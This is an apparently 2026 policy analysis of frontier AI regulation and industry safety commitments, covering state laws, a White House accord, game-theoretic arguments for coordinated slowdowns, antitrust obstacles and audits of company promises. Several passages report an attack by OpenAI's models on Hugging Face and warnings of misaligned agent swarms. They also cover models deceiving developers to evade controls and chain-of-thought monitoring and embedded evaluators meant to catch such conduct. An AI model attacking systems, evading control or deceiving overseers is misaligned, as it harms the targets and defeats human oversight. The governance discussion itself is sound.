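Industry trade groups hardly changed their positions on California's SB 53 after legislators cut parts of it to meet opposition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents, and three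 other business groups opposed the bill unless legislators changed it further. The last cuts were only days old, so some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

### Did narrowing the bill win a law or give too much away?

One argument for narrowing the bill is that SB 1047 never took effect, so it protected nobody. Newsom's term runs until January 2027, so supporters who held out for the full bill would have had to change his mind or wait more than two years for a new governor. If SB 53 removes 10 units of risk and SB 1047 would have removed 40, holding out would have made sense only if the stronger bill had more than a one-in-four chance of becoming law, and the delay would raise that threshold.

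The case against SB 53 is that it leaves out the provisions that could have stopped a dangerous release. It requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but nobody has to judge whether the explanation is good enough, and the people who read the reports must persuade someone else to act.

The attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what may have been lost by narrowing SB 1047's reporting rules in SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack. The law also requires developers to report models that deceive them to get round their controls, but not when this happens in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack. SB 1047 covered models that acted on their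 own in ways that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if we consider each cut separately. Newsom had already rejected a bill that could block releases, and there is little reason to think he would have signed another. But the Assembly committee had approved SB 53 by ten votes to none while it still included the audits, which would not have started until 2030. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have vetoed the bill over the audits, so its supporters may have given up more than they needed to.

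A strong law may not last after it passes. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

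### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path, except that the governor bargained over the bill instead of vetoing it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. Those changes removed the ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

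New York still went further than California in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Hochul presented her version as building on California's framework. SB 53 may therefore have both helped and hurt the RAISE Act, because it showed that a large state could regulate frontier developers but also gave Hochul a milder text to copy. Two governors rejected a power to block releases, which suggests that Wiener was right to drop it.

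Illinois legislators then passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal proposal appeared in June 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the proposal's sponsors, lists SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as leading frontier safety laws that the proposal would take over. Each new state law gives developers another reason to want a single national rule, which gives state legislators some influence over what that rule contains.

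The Trump administration evidently found even California's light approach too strict, because it opposed a Republican version in Utah. The bill, by state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, in some cases, publish plans to protect children who use their chatbots. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

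### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By then the administration preferred private understandings. In August 2026 it met the leading developers to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but it did not make the rules public, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

The US government returned to public promises on 29 September, when President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the meeting but did not sign. Amazon and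 Microsoft had both made the 2023 commitments.

The Accord has four layers. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not unintentionally hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent board committee will receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

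The 2023 commitments already included outside testing of models. The Accord adds outside checks on each company's controls and makes specific people there responsible for acting on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators earlier that month, so the third layer was a bigger step for the other four companies.

The signers left out much of what would make the promises easy to check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company can choose its own auditor, and the reported terms do not require it to publish the findings. The terms also lack a capability threshold at which a company must hold a model back, which the Seoul commitments included.

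Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text allows that legislators or regulators might later adopt its measures. The whole Accord therefore sits at the base of the pyramid. Companies may still have felt some threat from Congress. Two weeks earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A developer worried about that bill had a reason to show that the industry could supervise itself, as companies in other industries have done to avoid regulation.

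### Congress and the states at the end of 2026

The main dispute in Washington has been over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then tried to offer something in return for overriding the states. Their June 2026 draft would have combined frontier safety rules with a three-year limit on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have raised the annual budget of the federal centre for AI standards from $15 million to $100 million, which would have helped provide the staff and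 money that the pyramid requires. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected to the limit on their powers.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, would restore some of what California had cut. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Commerce Department official who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing outside auditors. It also lists loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is injured. The bill supports the view that a modest law can lead to a stronger one, but it is weak evidence because it has not passed.

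In exchange, the bill as introduced would again have preempted state law, stopping states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, criticized this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

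After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan's plan to leave stricter state laws in force shifted the proposed terms in the states' favour. She published an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress agrees to the plan, California's cuts would matter less, because the federal requirements would apply there too. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective, which might be hard when a state has stricter audits but slower incident reports.

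*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where the two sides were still arguing. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for one standard across all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia, who has since won a seat in Utah's Senate, said he would bring his bill back, and argued that even a three-year limit on state laws would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

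In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Congress that meets in January 2027 to press for frontier safety rules, but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats. That is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Supporters of a federal law will therefore need some Republican votes, and many more if Trump vetoes it.

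## Why do developers tie their commitments to what rivals do?

A developer that slows down alone bears the whole burden and may not make anyone safer, because a less careful rival can take the lead. Developers therefore prefer to promise restraint on condition that rivals also show restraint. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

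### The two-company game

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below measure how well each company does, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the leading developers soon after the July staff statement.

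A gains by racing even if it is certain that B will slow, so trust doesn't solve the problem, but an enforceable promise can. Suppose each company can sign a contract that says "I slow if you slow". If both sign, both must slow and each gets 3. If only A signs, the condition is not met, so both race and A gets the same 1 as before. Signing can therefore only help A, whereas an unconditional promise to slow could leave it with 0.

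The contract is worth little if B can sign it and race in secret. B gets 4 if A never finds out, and 1 if A finds out in time to race as well. If the chance of A finding out is *p*, cheating gives B an average of

*4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p.*

B gets 3 for keeping the promise, so B cheats unless the chance of detection is at least one in three. The required chance rises with the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to be at least 78 per cent.

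### When only trust is missing

Racing alone might be less attractive than the table assumes. The lone racer might lose control of its own models, or a government might fine it. Suppose racing alone is worth 2 to A instead of 4. A now prefers to slow if B slows, because 3 is better than 2, but still prefers to race if B races.

Neither company now has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. Each only has to believe that the other will slow. If A thinks the probability of this is *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from slowing and 1 + *q* from racing, so it slows only if *q* is above one half. Two companies that would both rather slow down can therefore still race because each doubts the other.

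An announcement may not remove the doubt, because even a company that intends to race wants its rival to believe it is slowing down. The company gets 2 if its rival slows and 1 if its rival races. Outside inspection could therefore help in this game as well, by showing each company what the other is doing.

A developer's incentive to race depends on how dangerous it thinks winning would be. A company that expects advanced AI to escape its control should place little value on building it first. But a company that expects a rival to be much more reckless may still think slowing down alone is the worst outcome.

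### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The promise took no account of rivals, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

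A large enough lead changes a company's payoffs because the company can slow down and stay in front. If slowing alone gave it a payoff of 2 instead of 0, it would slow down even while its rival raced.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training would not have helped anyone, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors continued. Anthropic wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In place of the old promise, the company committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

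Chris Painter of METR welcomed the openness but worried about the loss of firm thresholds. He told TIME that danger might increase gradually without ever reaching a point that set off an alarm. Another weakness of the new condition is that the promise lapses when developers are neck and neck, which is probably when they are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

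OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce it. A single careless developer can trigger a clause like this, whereas a promise to slow down if others do needs every leading developer to cooperate.

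### Amodei's three steps

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the whole industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models, he argued, are worth studying, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

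1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, with access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same. Amodei did not insist on a strict order, but one good reason to begin with evaluators is that they make cheating easier to detect before companies make promises they might be tempted to break. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. A company also loses much less by admitting evaluators when its rivals don't than by slowing down when its rivals don't.

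However, evaluators alone do not slow anything. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it stated in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Investors could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had no plan to slow down on its own.

### How rivals and governments responded

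Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

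Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a developer will sometimes hold a model back without waiting for its rivals, but delaying one release sets it back much less than a lasting slowdown would.

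Only Altman's reply committed a company to anything specific, and that commitment was to the step that required no coordination. The third step quickly met opposition. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The US and Chinese governments did agree later that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

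Some critics objected that developers had too much influence over the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader most, which may make the others less willing to join.

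### A shared promise to keep models monitorable

Developers may find it easier to agree to avoid one dangerous practice than to agree on how fast to develop AI overall. For example, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. A developer might get better performance from a model that reasons more in internal numbers that nobody can read. If one developer switched to such a model, its rivals would have a reason to follow.

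Before OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to prevent this. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed the work with OpenAI's board members and senior executives, and understood that they supported it. They wanted frontier companies to avoid any development that would make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring.

A promise to keep models' reasoning readable would restrict developers less than a general slowdown, because they could still improve their models in other ways. But it depends on developers trusting each other. A rival that believes OpenAI is about to abandon readable reasoning has less reason to keep its own. Korbak and colleagues complain that a press report about new, less monitorable designs undermined their work on limits agreed between companies. As of late 2026, that work was not known to have produced an agreement.

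### Measuring pace with pretraining data

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that developers could use to set common limits. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. They then test how well the model predicts text that it has not seen:

*log-perplexity = the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the token that came next).*

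A lower score means better predictions. If the score uses natural logarithms, *e* raised to the score is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The first two columns below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which used the company's own code as the test.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
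| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to reading the chain of thought. They could then set a new limit and milestone. He acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, so publishing them put the company at some disadvantage.

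Microsoft matched the disclosure by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with permission, and reporting a score of 0.819. The two companies' figures are directly comparable because their models divide text into tokens in the same way. It is hard to imagine a rival matching a promise to "be careful" so exactly. With a number, a company knows how to match another's restraint, and an evaluator can tell whether it has.

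Splitting a slowdown into successive limits can also make cheating less tempting. Suppose the original game is divided into ten stages, each worth a tenth of the payoffs. A company that cheats at the first stage gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. If its rival notices and both race from then on, it gets only 0.1 at each of the other nine stages, for a total of 1.3 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept to the limits. This works only if the companies expect further limits, because a company that cheats at the last stage has no future cooperation to lose.

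Perplexity has serious gaps as a measure, since it does not capture gains from teaching a model to reason after pretraining. thezvi points out that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, and a developer near the limit could put its effort into later training instead. OpenAI acknowledges this gap. It also accepts that other companies' data differ from its own, and that small improvements could bring larger jumps in ability as scores approach an unknown minimum.

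Anthropic had not published comparable figures. thezvi thinks securities law may be the reason, since the company was in a "quiet period" until 14 December following its share sale, and investors might ask why the number was missing from its prospectus.

### Could antitrust law forbid a slowdown?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds automatically, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output.

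Felstead, a legal researcher, compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers would pause work on similar models until it was safe to continue.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
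| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Developers sign a formal agreement | High | The terms that make it work are evidence of a restraint |

The game needs firm promises, checks and consequences for cheating, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would endanger the public, calling it an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more leniently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

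Their caution is understandable, because even public expressions of support seem to carry some legal risk. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The suit does not prove that they agreed to anything.

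AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

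Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, because the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. This may be true of sharing test methods or warnings about cyberattacks, which the authorities said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 guidance does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Officials' statements that safety cooperation is legal therefore do not establish that a joint slowdown would be legal.

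Congress could remove the problem by requiring all developers to stop at specified thresholds. Felstead points out that obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A law would also assure each company that its domestic rivals had to stop too, which a private promise cannot do.

### What Anthropic asked of Congress

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained and the company confirmed in October 2026, would have let the government stop a model, but only under strict conditions, which Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* and Wiblin describe:

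- The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department can act, and it must persuade a federal judge in Washington.
- The department must prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge gives its opinion no special weight.
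- An order expires after 45 days unless the department proves the whole case again.

Developers would also have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to regular evaluation. They could have paid the evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

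The leaked text would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Its list of powers that states would lose also included the power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin notes that a drafting gap left this clause unconnected to the part that overrides state law, but he thinks the intention was clear.

Critics thought the conditions would make the federal power almost useless. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin argues that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, accused Anthropic of breaking its own rule, stated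 in June, that Congress should not override the states unless the federal system was at least as strong as the best measures in Anthropic's proposed framework. Bores considered the draft weaker than that framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought it was worse than the bill on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also warned that without government licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

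Anthropic replied that the bill would let the government block dangerous releases and would replace voluntary promises with compulsory testing, openness and security. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a spokesperson told reporters that the bill followed the company's June framework. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, though he blamed communication. The company promised to rewrite the part on state law.

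Anthropic had reason to fear a government with wide discretion. The Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February, and export controls had forced it to suspend access to two models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock and Wiblin both accept that a hostile president could abuse the power to shut models down. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that a single official could not block action. This would make the power easier to use while keeping a judge involved.

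As drafted, the bill would have done more to reveal what rivals were doing than to restrain them. Evaluators would have visited every covered developer, but each could have kept racing until the danger was imminent. In his November outline for a law, Amodei goes further, asking not only for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators but also for speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own development, and rules to pace frontier development as a whole. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

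## Which promises have companies kept?

Researchers have checked AI companies' promises in two ways. Some look for evidence that a company did what it promised, and others examine how much the promise commits the company to do.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments or joined them later. The eight commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the team split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: security measures for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

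A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent.

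The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio to show where they came from, averaging 92 per cent. But half of the companies made no models that produce images or audio, and many of those got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that made such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none got all three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only 17 per cent matches the scores they report for individual companies.

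These scores measure public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publishing proof gets the same score as one that ignored it. This probably matters most for security, where companies have good reason to keep their methods secret. However, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The scores can also be too generous. The team gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material.

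The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, by giving a federal institute access to their models for testing.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took the second approach. They assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so.

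Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are only partly due to the difficulty of the standard.

The frameworks were especially weak in these areas:

- Unknown risks: most companies scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers they had not already listed.
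- Acceptable risk: every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.
- Loss of control: companies mostly described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards they would use.
- Independent oversight: seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

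Many frameworks also leave important decisions to the company's discretion. A developer that writes that it "may consider" a pause can comply by considering one only briefly. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a breach.

A company can ignore a strong safety framework or do more than a weak one requires. Anthropic scored 80 per cent in one study and 34 per cent in the other because the first measured whether it had done some loosely described things, while the second, the framework study, measured how strictly it had bound itself. Even a strict commitment may not last. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months after the framework study first appeared in December 2025.

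The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their written policies. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so some companies may question its choice of criteria. The grades also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the promises companies made after it.

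### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over those four years. This was unusually specific for a safety promise because it gave both an amount and a period.

Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing sources familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. One source said nobody had told the team how the company would calculate the 20 per cent or spread it over the four years.

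The wording left room for very different amounts. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes the promise. It then uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use each year, for a total of

*100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500.*

If a company promises 20 per cent of the 100 units it had secured at the start, it commits 20 units, or 1.3 per cent of the 1,500 it uses in total. Promising 20 per cent of everything it uses would commit 300 units, 15 times as much. The company could also leave most of the 20 units until the fourth year, so nobody could say in the first three that it had broken its promise.

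In mid-2024, after US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman wrote publicly that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety. In the original announcement, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, which partly supports its reply. But it set the computing power aside for controlling superintelligence, whereas "safety" can include routine work such as stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice.

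The Superalignment team evidently did not get what it expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the promise as written, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and the company is not known to have published how much computing power its safety work uses. Astral Codex Ten suggested that staff could demand information about how a company divides its computing power, and that information would help settle the question.

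### Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic and said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Reports of the pledge don't give a start date or define the phrase.

Others soon suggested what it should mean. On 21 September, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. On 29 September, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should have access equivalent to an employee's. It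 pointed out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model.

OpenAI was negotiating over access by early October. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers it dismissed that month, recalls that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements. In a post that thezvi quotes, he says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment, and that nobody had a good answer.

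OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets out the main terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with six staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, with confidential details removed at OpenAI's request |
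| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not reported | "Deep access", not defined | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

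The clearest evidence that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised comes from Transluce, one of the organisations that signed. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse its requests for more access.

Conversations with staff are also restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

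METR proposed a broad survey of ways OpenAI's models might misbehave, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed assessment was narrower, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI still had to agree on what a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would cover. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could therefore reveal a good deal about OpenAI's models without showing which of its other promises the company has kept.

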